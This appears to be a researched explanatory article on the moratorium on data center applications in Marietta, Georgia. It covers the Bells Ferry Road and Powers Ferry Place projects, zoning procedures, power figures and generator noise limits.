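# Marietta, Georgia's Data Center Moratorium Through 2027

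## What did Marietta's council decide in November 2026?

On Thursday 12 November 2026, the city council of Marietta, Georgia, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium on new data center applications through 31 December 2027. A moratorium is a local government's temporary halt on accepting or deciding certain applications. The council adopted this one in July 2026, after residents protested against two local projects, and it was due to expire on 31 December 2026. The extension takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026) reports the same vote and end date.

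WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026) quotes city officials as saying that the new moratorium "will immediately follow" the current one, so there is no gap in which a developer could file. If the council does not change the extension, the pause will last just under eighteen months in total.

On the morning of the meeting, the council was considering a vote to end the pause and replace it with permanent limits on data centers, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026). The council instead postponed the vote on the ordinance containing those limits.

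### The city and its government

Marietta is the seat of Cobb County, in the suburbs northwest of Atlanta. Its council's decisions apply only inside the city limits. Cobb County has a separate pause for unincorporated land, meaning land that belongs to no city, until 24 February 2027, according to East Cobb News' *Cobb extends data center moratorium with code changes coming*. East Cobb News' *Marietta delays data center request, issues moratorium* reports that some speakers at a July meeting came from unincorporated neighborhoods close to a proposed site. They could address the council, but they cannot vote in city elections.

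The council has seven members, one for each ward, and Mayor Steve Tumlin presides, according to the City of Marietta's *City Council Agenda Work Session Meeting Minutes* (2026). A request about a single property goes first to city staff, who write an analysis, and then to the planning commission, which holds a hearing and makes a recommendation before the council decides. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta weighs concerns over proposed data center* describes this process for 1155 Powers Ferry Place, where the self-storage company Prime Storage wanted to turn part of a building into a data center. The commission recommended approval 4–3. A week later the council postponed the case 7–0, and in August it approved the request 5–2, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*. Both council tallies total seven, so neither includes the mayor's vote.

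Changes to the city's own code take a different route. A proposal goes first to the council's Judicial/Legislative Committee, and it reaches a work session and then a regular council meeting only if the committee moves it forward. The City of Marietta's *2026 Deadlines / Meeting Dates for Legislative Items* (2025) lists the November round as 27 October for the committee, 9 November for the work session and 12 November for the council meeting.

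### What counts as a data center

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers with the power and cooling equipment they need. The data center at Powers Ferry Place would take up about 40% of the existing storage building, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). The building has 90,000 square feet, so the data center would occupy roughly 36,000.

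A moratorium on data centers needs a legal definition of one, and Marietta's zoning code has none. City staff pointed this out in their report on the Powers Ferry Place request, the City of Marietta's *Rezoning Application Analysis* (2026). One resident read from the analysis at the July meeting and asked why the council was considering the request at all.

Other local governments have written definitions of a data center, and the wording affects which facilities are covered. The Atlanta City Council (2024) defined a data center as a facility for the "storage, management, processing, or transmission of digital data" that houses computer or network equipment. Cobb County's *Chapter 134* (2026), a draft circulated in September 2026, includes the words "large scale" in its definition, which leaves room for argument about small facilities. Marietta has already had a dispute over what counts as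 a data center. Prime Storage applied for a "data infrastructure facility", and the Atlanta Community Press Collective reported that one of its representatives, former state senator Chuck Clay, told the council in July that the project was technically not a data center but a "transmission of information center". That distinction would not help the company under Atlanta's definition, which includes transmission, but Marietta's zoning code had no definition to test it against.

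A data center's size is usually given as the rate at which it draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The Powers Ferry Place project is an 18 MW facility, which would use 432 megawatt-hours of energy a day at full power. Tumlin told 95.5 WSB that the city's utility cannot support a project above 20 MW, and that one of 250 to 500 MW was "off the table". The dispute in Marietta is therefore about facilities less than a tenth the size of the large ones that have drawn protests elsewhere.

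### How the zoning tools work

Zoning divides a city's land into categories, each with a list of permitted uses. An owner who wants a use that isn't on the list has to ask the council for a rezoning, which often moves the property into a new category but can also change its permitted uses within the current one. The Powers Ferry Place site was zoned Community Retail Commercial (CRC), and the request in the City of Marietta analysis was for CRC "with an additional use". The 10.7 acres would stay commercial and gain one more permitted use.

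The council can attach binding conditions, called stipulations, to a rezoning. These often limit noise. In July, Prime Storage's representatives agreed to a limit of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night.

The ordinance that the council tabled in November would have required special land use permits for data centers and confined them to heavy industrial land. When the code requires such a permit, the owner must win a council vote on the specific project, even if the zoning already allows data centers. Without that requirement, an owner with the right zoning can generally go straight to building permits, and the council has no second chance to refuse the use.

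The council tabled the zoning ordinance in November rather than rejecting it, so it can take the ordinance up again. When the council tabled the Powers Ferry Place request on 8 July, opponents in the chamber cheered. Cheryl Richardson, the Ward 1 member who had asked for the delay, told them not to read it as opposition: "What I'm saying is, I have questions". The request passed five weeks later.

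A moratorium stops new applications while the city works out what its rules should be, so that nobody can get a project in under rules the city is about to change. Unlike a rezoning or a permit, it doesn't decide anything about a particular piece of land. Marietta's council previously imposed a six-month moratorium on new apartment buildings in April 2023, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. It exempted zoning applications already on file and authorized the city to hire a consultant to review its regulations if needed.

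### What the pause covers and what it leaves alone

This account of the terms of both data center moratoria relies on news coverage and the city's brief statement, not the ordinances, agenda packets or minutes. Those sources establish the dates and the main exemptions, but not how the ordinances define a data center or exactly which kinds of application they cover.

The July moratorium applied to new data center applications and was to last "through at least Dec. 31", according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026). East Cobb News described it as a halt on *considering* any other data center requests. The distinction makes little difference to a developer, since an application is of little use if the council will not consider it. It matters more in practice whether "applications" means only rezonings or also building permits and business licenses,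 which is unclear. The nearby city of Milton's pause is broad, covering any application to create or operate a data center, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026).

Two sites were exempt from the moratorium in July. One was Powers Ferry Place, where the application was already before the council. Exempting it fits what the city did with apartments in 2023, but it also meant that Marietta's only active data center proposal went ahead during the moratorium.

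The other was a site on Bells Ferry Road, where the council had approved zoning that allows a data center. The petition *Stop the data center in Marietta GA* dates the unanimous vote to 11 June 2025 but overstates it as a vote for "the construction of a data center". By the time protesters came to the council meeting of 10 June 2026, city officials had said that no project was in the works and that there was no agreement for electricity with Marietta Power, the city-owned utility, according to East Cobb News' *Citizens urge Marietta City Council to scuttle data center*. There was still no proposal for the site in August. The exemption therefore keeps open the option of building a data center there, which may worry neighbors more than a specific project would, since nobody can yet say what would be built.

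The November vote probably carried these exemptions forward. City officials and reporters described it as an extension of the existing moratorium, and an extension would normally keep the same terms, but only the text of the ordinance could confirm this. Whether the exemptions continued hardly matters for Powers Ferry Place, because the council approved that rezoning in August and a halt on new applications does not undo it. It could matter a good deal for Bells Ferry Road if a developer comes forward in 2027.

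The moratorium also does not affect existing data centers. Prime Storage's representatives said in July that one had operated next to the Powers Ferry Place site for years. The moratorium leaves the zoning code unchanged, and in July 2026 that code had no definition of a data center. If the moratorium expires at the end of 2027 and the council has adopted no new rules, developers will be able to apply under the same code.

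The current extension is due to end on 31 December 2027, but it could end sooner, whether or not the ordinance has a clause on early repeal. The council was ready to consider ending the July pause seven weeks ahead of schedule. The council could also vote for another extension.

### The council's reason

Council members said they extended the moratorium to allow more time. One member said the extension would let the mayor and council "continue gathering information, hear from the people, and from our constituents", 95.5 WSB reported. Another cited public trust, saying people get angry when they feel that their local government does not represent them.

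In July the emphasis had been more technical, on giving the city time for further studies and possible changes to its zoning rules. "We just want to make sure we're doing the right thing," Tumlin said then. By November the city had drafted new rules, so the council cannot have held back for lack of a proposal. Residents who spoke at the November meeting thanked the council for the extension but criticized it for poor transparency. One told the members that they should go out and ask people for their views instead of waiting for people to come to them.

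The member's statement includes no list of studies, no date for a public hearing and no deadline for a new draft. It is vaguer than the 2023 apartment moratorium, which at least came with authority to hire a consultant.

### Timeline

As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports of further council action on data centers. The city's calendar listed a committee meeting on 24 November, a work session on 7 December and the next regular council meeting on 9 December.

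| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Council approves zoning that allows a data center on Bells Ferry Road |
| 10 June 2026 | Residents protest at a council meeting and ask for a moratorium |
| 1 July 2026 | Planning commission recommends the Powers Ferry Place data center, 4–3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Council adopts the first moratorium, through 31 December 2026 |
| 8 July 2026 | Council tables the Powers Ferry Place request, 7–0 |
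| 12 August 2026 | Council approves the Powers Ferry Place request, 5–2 |
| 12 November 2026 | Council extends the moratorium through 31 December 2027 |
| 12 November 2026 | Council tables the data center zoning ordinance |
| 9 December 2026 | Next regular council meeting on the city's calendar |
| 31 December 2026 | First moratorium expires |
| 1 January 2027 | Extension takes effect |
| 31 December 2027 | Extension expires, unless the council changes the date |

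## How did the Bells Ferry Road project lead to the first pause?

The site at 1751 Bells Ferry Road covers about 31 acres beside Interstate 75. In June 2025 the council voted unanimously to rezone it from CRC to light industrial so that a developer could build a data center campus there. Some neighbors learned of the vote only a year later, when the developer's plan already had problems. They came to City Hall to demand that the council reverse the rezoning, and four weeks later the council adopted its first moratorium.

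### The rezoning

The Atlanta real estate firm Grind Capital Group, doing business as MMM Acquisitions LLC, applied to build two buildings totaling 347,200 square feet. Each would have only two stories but stand 105 feet tall, higher than a typical eight-story building, according to The Georgia Sun's *Not in My Backyard* (2026). The plan also included a stormwater pond and a four-acre electrical substation to convert high-voltage power for use on the site. The land was mostly empty, with a cell tower in the middle and five billboards along the interstate, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council approves plan for 31-acre data center*. The council also approved a permit to move the tower, according to Hoodline's *Marietta Neighbors Go to War Over 108MW Data Center Next Door* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cites the council's minutes.

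The Georgia Sun dates the vote to 17 June 2025, but the city's notices suggest 11 June. The City of Marietta's *City Council to Meet June 9th and June 11th* (2025) lists a regular council meeting for Wednesday 11 June, and its *City Council to Meet June 25th* (2025) lists committee meetings as the next round. Neither mentions a meeting on 17 June. The Georgia Sun article also gets the weekday of the June 2026 protest wrong, so its dates are less trustworthy than the city's calendar.

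City staff called the plan a "significant opportunity" to make better use of the property and expected it to bring considerable tax revenue to the city and its school system. But the site was close to homes in Barrington Overlook, a finished neighborhood, and Greenhouse, which was still under construction. Staff warned the council against granting variances, which are exceptions to zoning standards, on building height, landscape buffers, tree density and the distance between buildings and property lines. They also thought the developer needed more variances than its application suggested, writing that the proposal appeared to follow the regulations but "closer inspection reveals the contrary".

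The planning commission recommended approval anyway. At the council meeting, Ward 6 member Andre Sims asked about heat from the buildings, and the developer acknowledged there would be "a lot of heat". Sims voted yes. The city did not require an independent study of environmental or health effects before the vote, and opponents raised this omission repeatedly in 2026.

### What the developer promised

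Kevin Moore, the developer's attorney, told the council that the project would bring more than $70 million in tax revenue and employ 40 people, according to East Cobb News' *Citizens to protest forthcoming Bells Ferry Road data center* (2026). The developer would also pay for the substation without passing the cost on to Marietta Power's customers.

The substation promise is the most useful of these to residents because it addresses a cost that could otherwise end up on their bills. The $70 million tax estimate is harder to use because the coverage gives no period for it, and a smaller project would presumably bring in less. Opponents put the number of permanent jobs at 5 to 20, and even one defender of the rezoning gave a reason to doubt the figure of 40. In a comment below the East Cobb News article, this reader described touring a 108 MW data center under construction in Texas that would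 have fewer than 30 full-time employees.

The same commenter, who claimed to have attended every meeting on the case, listed several conditions of the zoning approval. A data center would have to use closed-loop cooling and pay the market rate for electricity plus 3%. The developer would have to lower part of the site by about 60 feet so that the buildings did not rise above the ground level of the townhomes next door. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of binding conditions, but Data Center Map's *GrindCap Marietta Campus*, an entry in an industry database, also mentions closed-loop cooling and describes plans to screen the buildings from nearby homes with grading and trees. If the rezoning includes the conditions as the commenter described them, they would also bind a later developer, and so would protect neighbors more than the attorney's spoken statements.

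### Why the power figures differ

The most common figure for the site is 108 MW. Data Center Map uses it for the whole campus, but gives IT loads of 48 MW for the larger building and 24 MW for the smaller one, which add up to 72 MW. IT load is the power that the computers themselves use, excluding cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. In *1751 Bells Ferry Road*, DC Byte, another industry database, also gives 72 MW as the planned IT load of the campus.

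The remaining 36 MW is most likely for cooling and other overheads, which would add half as much again to what the computers use and bring the campus's total draw at full power to 108 MW. The Georgia Sun calls the 108 MW figure the "total power draw". It also reports that the developer's attorney compared it to the draw of 80,000 homes, which works out at 1.35 kilowatts per home, a plausible average for an American household.

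None of these sources shows the calculation, however. The 108 MW could instead be the capacity of the electrical connection, including some spare capacity. The Georgia Sun lists 48 and 24 MW as what the buildings would draw, but doesn't mention that these add up to less than its own total. Hoodline describes the full 108 MW as IT load, which contradicts both databases and is probably a mistake.

In June 2026 the city gave a different figure, saying that the original proposal would have allowed up to 100 MW of power. It then discussed smaller "power purchase amounts", so the 100 MW was probably the most that Marietta Power would have supplied to the site at any one time. If so, it should be compared with the 108 MW figure, not the 72 MW one. The city did not say whether it had rounded the developer's figure down or was describing a separate offer.

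### The plan had stalled before the protest

The project became a public controversy after the 100 MW proposal that the council had seen "fell through", as East Cobb News put it in reporting the city's statement. The city said that more recent talks had concerned 60 MW or less, and that "even those conversations have stalled". If overheads took the same share of power as in the original plan, 60 MW would run about 40 MW of computers, a little over half of what the developer first planned.

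The city also said a data center on the property would not strain the grid or hurt existing customers, because of the "careful structure of any potential agreement". There was no agreement, so residents had no terms to check. The city seems to have been describing what it intended to negotiate.

Some of the coverage made the project sound much more imminent. Hoodline said in early June that permits and utility work were the likely next steps. In July the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Proposed data center on Powers Ferry Place in Marietta faces backlash* (2026) described a data center 15 minutes to the north that the council had approved "less than a month ago". This was almost certainly the Bells Ferry Road project, whose approval was nearly thirteen months old. A resident who relied on these articles could reasonably have believed that the council had just voted and that construction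 would start soon.

### The protest of 10 June 2026

Several groups promoted the protest. An anonymous website headed "Not for Us—Cobb County" urged people to attend the council meeting, wear red and support a permanent ban on data centers. Cobb Democrats' *CCDC Statement on the Bells Ferry Data Center* (2026) encouraged party members to speak and credited organizers from a group called A Better Cobb with the request to wear red. Many of those who came were younger activists associated with the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), according to East Cobb News.

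The city and the organizers were already arguing about the kind of meeting it would be. The website had advertised a public hearing. On the Friday before the meeting, the city announced that it was aware of "misinformation" and that the agenda had no hearing, town hall or discussion item on data centers. The city was right about the agenda, but the announcement irritated people who knew that anyone may speak about any subject during the public comment period. Some replied on the city's Facebook page that officials seemed to be discouraging them from coming.

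Dozens came. There were more people than the chamber could hold, and chants of "Not for us!" from outside interrupted the meeting, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council faces opposition over data center plans* (2026). The speakers worried about noise, pollution and electricity bills, but they did not all want the same thing:

- Diana Martin, who lives nearby and said she belonged to no political group, asked the council to reverse the rezoning.
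- Perry Barrett, another neighbor, wore a DSA shirt and held up petition signatures. Barrett asked for a moratorium until the city had carried out an environmental impact study.
- Gabriel Sanchez, a Democratic state representative whose district includes a sliver of Marietta, told the council to "put something else on this land".

An online petition, *Stop the data center from being built off Bells Ferry Rd*, collected more than 2,300 signatures. It asked the authorities to reconsider the approval, look at other sites and commission impact assessments. It also claimed that nobody in the area wanted the data center, though some residents had spoken in favor of the plan in 2025. A second petition, *Stop the data center in Marietta GA*, alleged that the project involved eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use. But a rezoning doesn't take anybody's land, and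 a private developer had requested this one.

Tracy Stevenson, a Marietta resident and the first speaker, told the protesters that their facts did not add up. Stevenson claimed to be neither for nor against a data center and said what the council had approved "isn't about AI". "There is no deal," Stevenson said. "We do not know what we do not know."

Stevenson was right that there was no deal, and the city had said the same. But without an active project, nobody could say whether the computers would run AI. Martin's request didn't depend on a deal, because Martin wanted the council to change the zoning, which was in force whether or not anyone had a contract for electricity. If anything, the council would find it easier to reconsider the zoning before a developer had spent money on construction.

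### Did the city give enough notice?

Much of the anger was about how the council made its decision. The city told WSB-TV that the rezoning had followed public notice, public comment and a two-and-a-half-hour town hall meeting. JoAnne Cheek, who has lived near the site for 30 years, responded, "That was not advertised enough." Cobb Democrats also complained of "minimal citizen input".

These accounts can all be true, because a city can follow every notice rule and still fail to reach most of the people who live near a site. East Cobb News reported that the rezoning had gone through the usual notice procedures, and none of the protesters it quoted identified a step the city had skipped.

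The town hall supports the city's case less than it seems to. The commenter who defended the rezoning dated a town hall led by Ward 1 council member Cheryl Richardson to December 2025 or January 2026, about six months after the vote. The city may have meant a different, earlier event, but if it meant this one, residents were asking questions about a decision the council had already made.

### From the protest to the July vote

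The council did not respond to the speakers on 10 June, and the agenda had nothing for it to vote on. On 8 July it voted unanimously to stop considering new data center applications through 31 December.

The protest and the Powers Ferry Place application, which was before the council on the same night, both help explain the change. The council could wait on Bells Ferry Road because it had no active project, but a developer was ready to build at Powers Ferry Place, and that application showed that more requests could arrive while the city still had no rules for them. It also drew new opponents. Jean Allred of Marietta Blue Ladies United, a progressive group, told the Atlanta Community Press Collective before the July meeting that the group's members wanted a moratorium until the city had regulations.

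The council also had political reasons to act. Sam Foster, who had nearly defeated Tumlin in the 2025 mayoral election, spoke against the data center in June, and other speakers hinted at consequences in the next city election, in 2027. Cobb County had already paused applications in February, giving the council a nearby example. No council member is on record naming Bells Ferry Road as the reason for the moratorium. Arguably, the site created the demand for a pause and Powers Ferry Place made it urgent.

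A temporary pause was the easiest of the protesters' June requests for the council to grant, because it did not affect either disputed site. Chris Conley, a former NFL player who spoke at the July meeting, called the moratorium necessary but criticized the council's "laissez-faire attitude toward these rezonings".

### Why the rezoning survived the pause

A new zoning category stays with the land even if the developer drops the project or sells the property. The council had approved the rezoning of 1751 Bells Ferry Road in 2025, so the owner did not need to make another zoning request that a moratorium could block.

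To undo that decision, the council would have to rezone the land again, which would require a new hearing and vote. The owner could object, and might claim a vested right to build under the 2025 zoning. A broad moratorium could still have delayed the project by holding up building permits, but the council exempted the site.

The land therefore remains zoned light industrial, and a data center is still permitted there, but none is under development. *Grindcap*, an entry in a third industry database, Baxtel, lists the larger building as "In Doubt", the database's label for projects that face regulatory or community opposition. The city had issued no permits for the building as of 2026, according to the entry. Data Center Map still lists the campus as planned.

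Electricity is probably a bigger obstacle than the moratorium or the protesters. Tumlin's 20 MW ceiling is a third of the 60 MW discussed in the most recent talks, and less than the IT load of the smaller of the two buildings.

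## Why did the council approve a data center at Powers Ferry Place during the pause?

The council exempted Prime Storage's Powers Ferry Place application from the July moratorium, then approved it 5–2 on 12 August with several conditions, mostly about noise. News coverage doesn't record why the five members voted yes. They probably gave weight to the project's small size, its location near an existing data center, the conditions the company accepted and the fact that it had applied before the pause.

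The exemption was awkward, though, because the council decided this case without the new rules that it had paused later applications to consider.

### What Prime Storage asked for

Prime Storage filed the request, case Z2026-12, on 19 May 2026. The company is a subsidiary of Prime Group Holdings, a real estate private equity firm in Saratoga Springs, New York. Prime Group had announced in April that it planned to develop data centers across its properties in dense urban and suburban markets, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective. It wanted to create a "hyper-connected, low latency network". Latency is the delay between a request for data and the response.

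The application described the Marietta facility in more local terms, as "mission critical" infrastructure for users that need quick responses, such as hospitals and traffic control systems. The two descriptions are compatible, since a national network could consist of many small facilities that each serve nearby customers. But opponents had some reason to suspect that Prime Storage might want more than one data center in Marietta.

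The site lies between Interstate 75 and the Elme Apartments, with a Rodeway Inn to the south. Two neighborhoods in unincorporated Cobb County, Tuxedo Estates and Sun Valley Estates, are nearby. According to East Cobb News' *Marietta Planning Commission forwards data center proposal*, the new project is a 12 MW facility that could expand to 18 MW, and it is smaller than the existing data center at 1130 Powers Ferry Place. City staff analyzed the project at the full 18 MW.

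### How much of the property would change?

In its application, Prime Storage said that the data center would take up about 40% of the building and that only 22% would be for "mission critical" use. The smaller figure counts only the server hall.

| Space | Square feet | Share of building |
|---|---|---|
| Server hall ("white space") | 21,570 | 22% |
| Power and cooling equipment ("grey space") | 15,365 | 16% |
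| Offices and administration | 6,317 | 6% |
| Total | 43,252 | 44% |

The percentages in the table assume a building of about 98,000 square feet, the size at which the 21,570-square-foot server hall would take up 22%. News reports put the building at 90,000 square feet, which would raise the server hall's share to 24%. The servers and their support equipment would take up 38% of the larger building or 41% of the smaller one, so "about 40%" is right either way. Including the offices raises the total to between 44% and 48%. The company may have left the offices out because the storage business would use them too, but the application doesn't give a reason.

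The 40% figure describes the project more fairly. Prime Storage classed the grey space as "support functions" compatible with the existing commercial zoning, but the equipment there would have no purpose without the servers.

Neither percentage includes the land outside. The company described the outdoor equipment as "limited" and said it would not significantly expand the building. City staff wrote that the exterior would change significantly, because the plan would demolish most of the outdoor rows of storage units for a support area. This area probably matters more to the neighbors than the server hall, since outdoor machinery would be the main source of noise.

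Some news coverage made the project sound much larger than it was. *Marietta council approves data center despite six-month moratorium* (Dillon, 2026) and WSB-TV both called it an "11-acre data center", but 11 acres is roughly the size of the whole property, and the server hall would cover half an acre.

### What city staff found

Staff's main problems with the request were that the zoning code had no relevant rules, the company had supplied too little technical information, and the project conflicted with the city's comprehensive plan.

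The code did not distinguish small data centers from large ones, and it had no standards for their equipment, noise or screening. Staff therefore had to review the request under existing commercial categories, which they warned "may not fully address" what is unusual about data centers. They suggested that the city consider data centers in future code updates.

Staff also lacked facts about the project, so better rules alone would not have been enough. Prime Storage said it would enclose outdoor equipment and use closed-loop air cooling, but it gave no specifications that would let staff check how these systems would work. Staff noted that this kind of cooling saves water but needs more high-velocity fans. The data appendix lists both expected water use and wastewater as "not provided". The missing details also made it hard to judge the effect on Rottenwood Creek. The creek's floodplain covers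 about 2.5% of the property, although the concept plan showed no construction there.

The comprehensive plan, the city's long-range guide to land use, designates the site as part of a Regional Activity Center, an area for medium- and high-intensity offices and commerce. Staff thought a data center, with its large machinery and constant demand for electricity, was closer to an industrial use. They concluded that the request was "not consistent with the Comprehensive Plan", even though the land would keep its commercial zoning.

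Staff also disagreed with the company about whether the property needed a new use. The company promised in its application to modernize "underutilized commercial space", but staff found that the storage business was economically viable and saw no sign of underutilization.

Some of the findings helped the applicant. The data center would bring little traffic, the site had more than enough parking, and staff identified no additional impacts on public infrastructure or services. Staff made that last finding without the water and wastewater figures, which weakens it. The analysis also confirmed that Marietta Power serves the site, but it did not cover what supplying 18 MW would involve. Under "special conditions", it listed only the name of a contact at the utility.

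### Did staff recommend denial?

The city's Department of Development Services listed problems with the request and asked for more information, but its analysis did not advise the council to approve or deny it. East Cobb News had also reported before the planning commission's hearing that staff made no recommendation. Laura Murdoch, who lives in the East Cobb and Powers Ferry area, was mistaken when she wrote to the council in July that the department had "explicitly recommended a total denial".

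On smaller matters, they advised against granting variances for existing problems on the site, such as a chain-link fence where the code requires a solid one. They also proposed a stipulation that two billboards could stay for this project but would face another review if anyone redeveloped the land later.

Murdoch may have treated the conflict with the comprehensive plan as a recommendation. Jean Allred of Marietta Blue Ladies United was more accurate in calling the analysis "overwhelmingly not supportive". Still, the council's August approval did not overrule its professional staff, who had raised serious and partly unanswered questions about the project.

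### The planning commission and the July hearing

The planning commission voted 4–3 on 1 July to recommend approval. Several dozen people attended, many with concerns carried over from Bells Ferry Road. Don Barth, who lives near the Prime Storage site, was more measured than most. He thought the project "could be a good use" but said there wasn't enough information and it was too close to homes. David Baker, a neighbor who works as a corporate computer analyst, said nobody knew what the technology would look like in ten years and asked whether this was really the only use planned.

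The narrow vote encouraged opponents. State Representative Gabriel Sanchez contrasted it with earlier unanimous approvals and took it as a sign that public pressure was working. But some residents had only just heard about the project. Aujé Herndon, a DSA organizer, learned of it a week before the commission voted.

On 8 July the council voted 7–0 to table the request. East Cobb News attributed the delay to Joseph Goldstein, who represents Ward 7, which includes the site, while the Atlanta Community Press Collective focused on Cheryl Richardson, who wanted to hear from a sound engineer first. Both most likely wanted more time. Parks Huff, the company's attorney, had argued that the nearby data center operated without incident. Richardson replied that "just because we've done it once doesn't mean we should do it twice."

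Despite the delay, two opponents still expected the council to approve the project in August. Taylor Arnold, an activist in Cobb County, called the delay "pandering." Sam Foster, the former mayoral candidate, thought Prime Storage had proposed a small facility because it would be "easier for the council to swallow" and would open the way for more.

### The case for and against the project

Supporters argued that Marietta needed computing close to the people who use it. Robert Moser, Prime Storage's chief executive, told the council in August that his mother's medical emergency had prompted the idea by showing how services suffer without real-time responses. Huff had told the planning commission that "latency is a problem" in the area, especially for medical uses.

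Physics gives this argument little support. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 125 miles per millisecond, so using a data center 20 miles away, about the distance to downtown Atlanta, adds around a third of a millisecond to a round trip. That delay is too short to affect a hospital or traffic signal. Longer delays usually come from indirect network routes, congestion or slow software. A local facility might reduce some of these delays if it gave customers a better connection, but Prime Storage would need to show that with measurements, and neither the application's text nor the news coverage includes any. Sanchez also asked why the area needed a second data center beside the first.

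Moser made a broader economic case, predicting that nearly 50 companies and 1,500 jobs could come to the area over a decade. That is far more than the limited on-site staff in the city's analysis would suggest. The Cobb Chamber of Commerce and an engineer from a local consulting firm also supported the project. Dana Johnson of Select Cobb, the chamber's economic development arm, told the council that the data center was "no different than any other type of infrastructure that you control".

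Moser also tried to distinguish the project from the AI data centers that have drawn protests around the country. One supporter told WSB-TV (2026) that the facility was "not a data center", did not store data and had "nothing to do with AI". This was probably Moser, to whom East Cobb News attributes some of the same words. But the application called the project a "data processing facility" that would provide "computing and data needs", which is an ordinary description of a data center.

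The claim about AI is harder to check. If a third of the 18 MW went to cooling and other overhead, the servers would still use about 560 watts per square foot of the server hall. That density is high for conventional business computing and would suit AI hardware, though it doesn't prove that anyone plans to install it. None of the reported conditions limits what the computers may run.

Opponents raised many objections, including air pollution, water use, electricity rates and the effect on wildlife. Murdoch called data centers "ghost buildings" that employ almost nobody and leave the neighbors with the noise. Another letter writer warned that approval would set a precedent for industrial development near homes. Some of these concerns apply much more strongly to a campus of 100 MW or more than to this project. The concerns about precedent and noise were more specific to Powers Ferry Place,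 and council members spent much of their time on noise.

### How loud could it be?

Marietta's noise ordinance limits the sound reaching a residential property to 65 dBA from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and 60 dBA overnight. The dBA scale gives less weight to low-pitched sounds, which people hear less well. In July, Prime Storage offered to meet stricter limits. The conditions attached in August, as East Cobb News reported them, returned to the city's existing limits.

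| Standard | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| City limit at homes | 65 dBA | 60 dBA |
| Prime Storage's July offer | 60 decibels | 50 decibels |
| August stipulation, as reported | City limit | City limit |

This is a large difference at night. Ten decibels is a tenfold difference in sound power, and most people hear it as roughly a doubling of loudness. If the reported stipulation is the only binding limit, the council gave up a significant concession the company had already made publicly. But East Cobb News did not print the whole motion, which may include the stricter limits. The July offer was also less precise than the ordinance. The coverage does not specify where the noise would be measured, and a limit of 50 decibels beside a generator would be far stricter than the same limit at an apartment window.

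The ordinance sets separate limits of 84 dBC by day and 79 at night, using a scale that counts low-pitched sound almost in full. These limits matter because Murdoch and others feared a constant low drone from cooling fans, which a dBA measurement can understate. But they are 19 decibels higher than the dBA limits, so a hum could bother people at home without exceeding either limit.

A stipulation to obey "existing city noise limits" may also not protect residents of Tuxedo Estates and Sun Valley Estates, which are outside the city. It would clearly protect them only if the council wrote it to cover sound reaching homes beyond the city boundary.

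### Why several generators are louder than one

Data centers keep backup generators for power failures, when several may have to run at once. Decibels are logarithmic, so the combined level is not the sum of the individual ones. If *n* machines each produce a level *L* at the same listening point, the total is:

*L* + 10 log₁₀(*n*)

Suppose each generator alone would produce 50 dBA at a nearby apartment. Two would produce 53 dBA. Four would produce 56 dBA, because 10 log₁₀(4) is about 6. That would meet the city's overnight limit of 60 dBA but exceed the 50 dBA that Prime Storage offered in July. To keep four generators within 50 dBA combined, the company would need to limit each one to 44 dBA.

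Louder generators would change the result. Two that each just met the 60 dBA limit would break it together, producing 63 dBA. If cooling fans added another 50 dBA to the four generators in the example, the total would be about 57 dBA.

These numbers are only illustrations, since the company had not given staff the specifications needed for a real calculation. The formula also assumes that the machines are equally loud at the listening point. In practice, some would be farther away or behind a barrier, so a sound engineer would have to calculate each machine's noise level separately.

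Even so, Richardson raised a good objection in August, telling the council that the sound study did not cover what would happen with multiple backup generators running. A study based on one generator would understate the noise from four equal ones by 6 decibels, which could determine whether the site met its limit.

Huff answered that several generators had run together only twice in the last couple of years at the neighboring data center, each time for only a few hours. This is some reassurance about how often residents would be disturbed, but it doesn't show how loud the generators would be. Running them for a few hours during a nighttime power failure could still violate the limit. The neighboring center's record is a useful guide only if the new facility has similar equipment and an equally reliable power supply.

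### The August vote and its conditions

The council heard more than two hours of comment and discussion on 12 August. State representative Mary Frances Williams, a Democrat from Marietta who had recently held a town hall on data centers, said the proposal still raised unanswered concerns. An opponent demanded to know what was on four fully redacted pages in the agenda file, got no answer and left under police escort. The city had also blacked out the applicant's name on the application, but the company's full name appears in a constitutional challenge to the current zoning in the same file.

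Goldstein then moved to approve the request with a long set of stipulations. East Cobb News reported that these included:

- constant monitoring of the data center site;
- an independent sound study to measure noise levels;
- compliance with the city's existing noise limits;
- silencing of the coolers and generators;
- a promise by Prime Storage not to build another data center at its other Marietta facilities.

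The sound study could be the most useful of these, depending on its timing. If the company must complete it before construction, the city could still require changes to the design. A study done afterward can only show whether the equipment is too loud, and fixing that may be expensive. The council delayed the case in July so that members could learn more about noise, then approved the project before the independent study was done.

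"Silencing" is also vague without a target noise level, because generators and fans can be made quieter and still be loud. In July the company described specific measures, including enclosed generators and a 10-foot sound-blocking fence, but the published list of stipulations does not include them.

The promise about other sites addresses Foster's warning and Prime Group's national plans. It probably has little practical effect, because Prime Storage would normally need a rezoning to put a data center on another commercial property in Marietta, and the council could refuse that even without the promise. The promise also does not bind other storage companies or rule out a later request to expand at Powers Ferry Place.

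Richardson and Daniel Gaddis of Ward 3 voted no. Assuming the council's membership was the same as in the City of Marietta's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January, the yes votes came from Goldstein, Jason Waters, Byron "Tee" Anderson, M. Carlyle Kent and Andre Sims. Opponents in the room chanted "Vote them out!"

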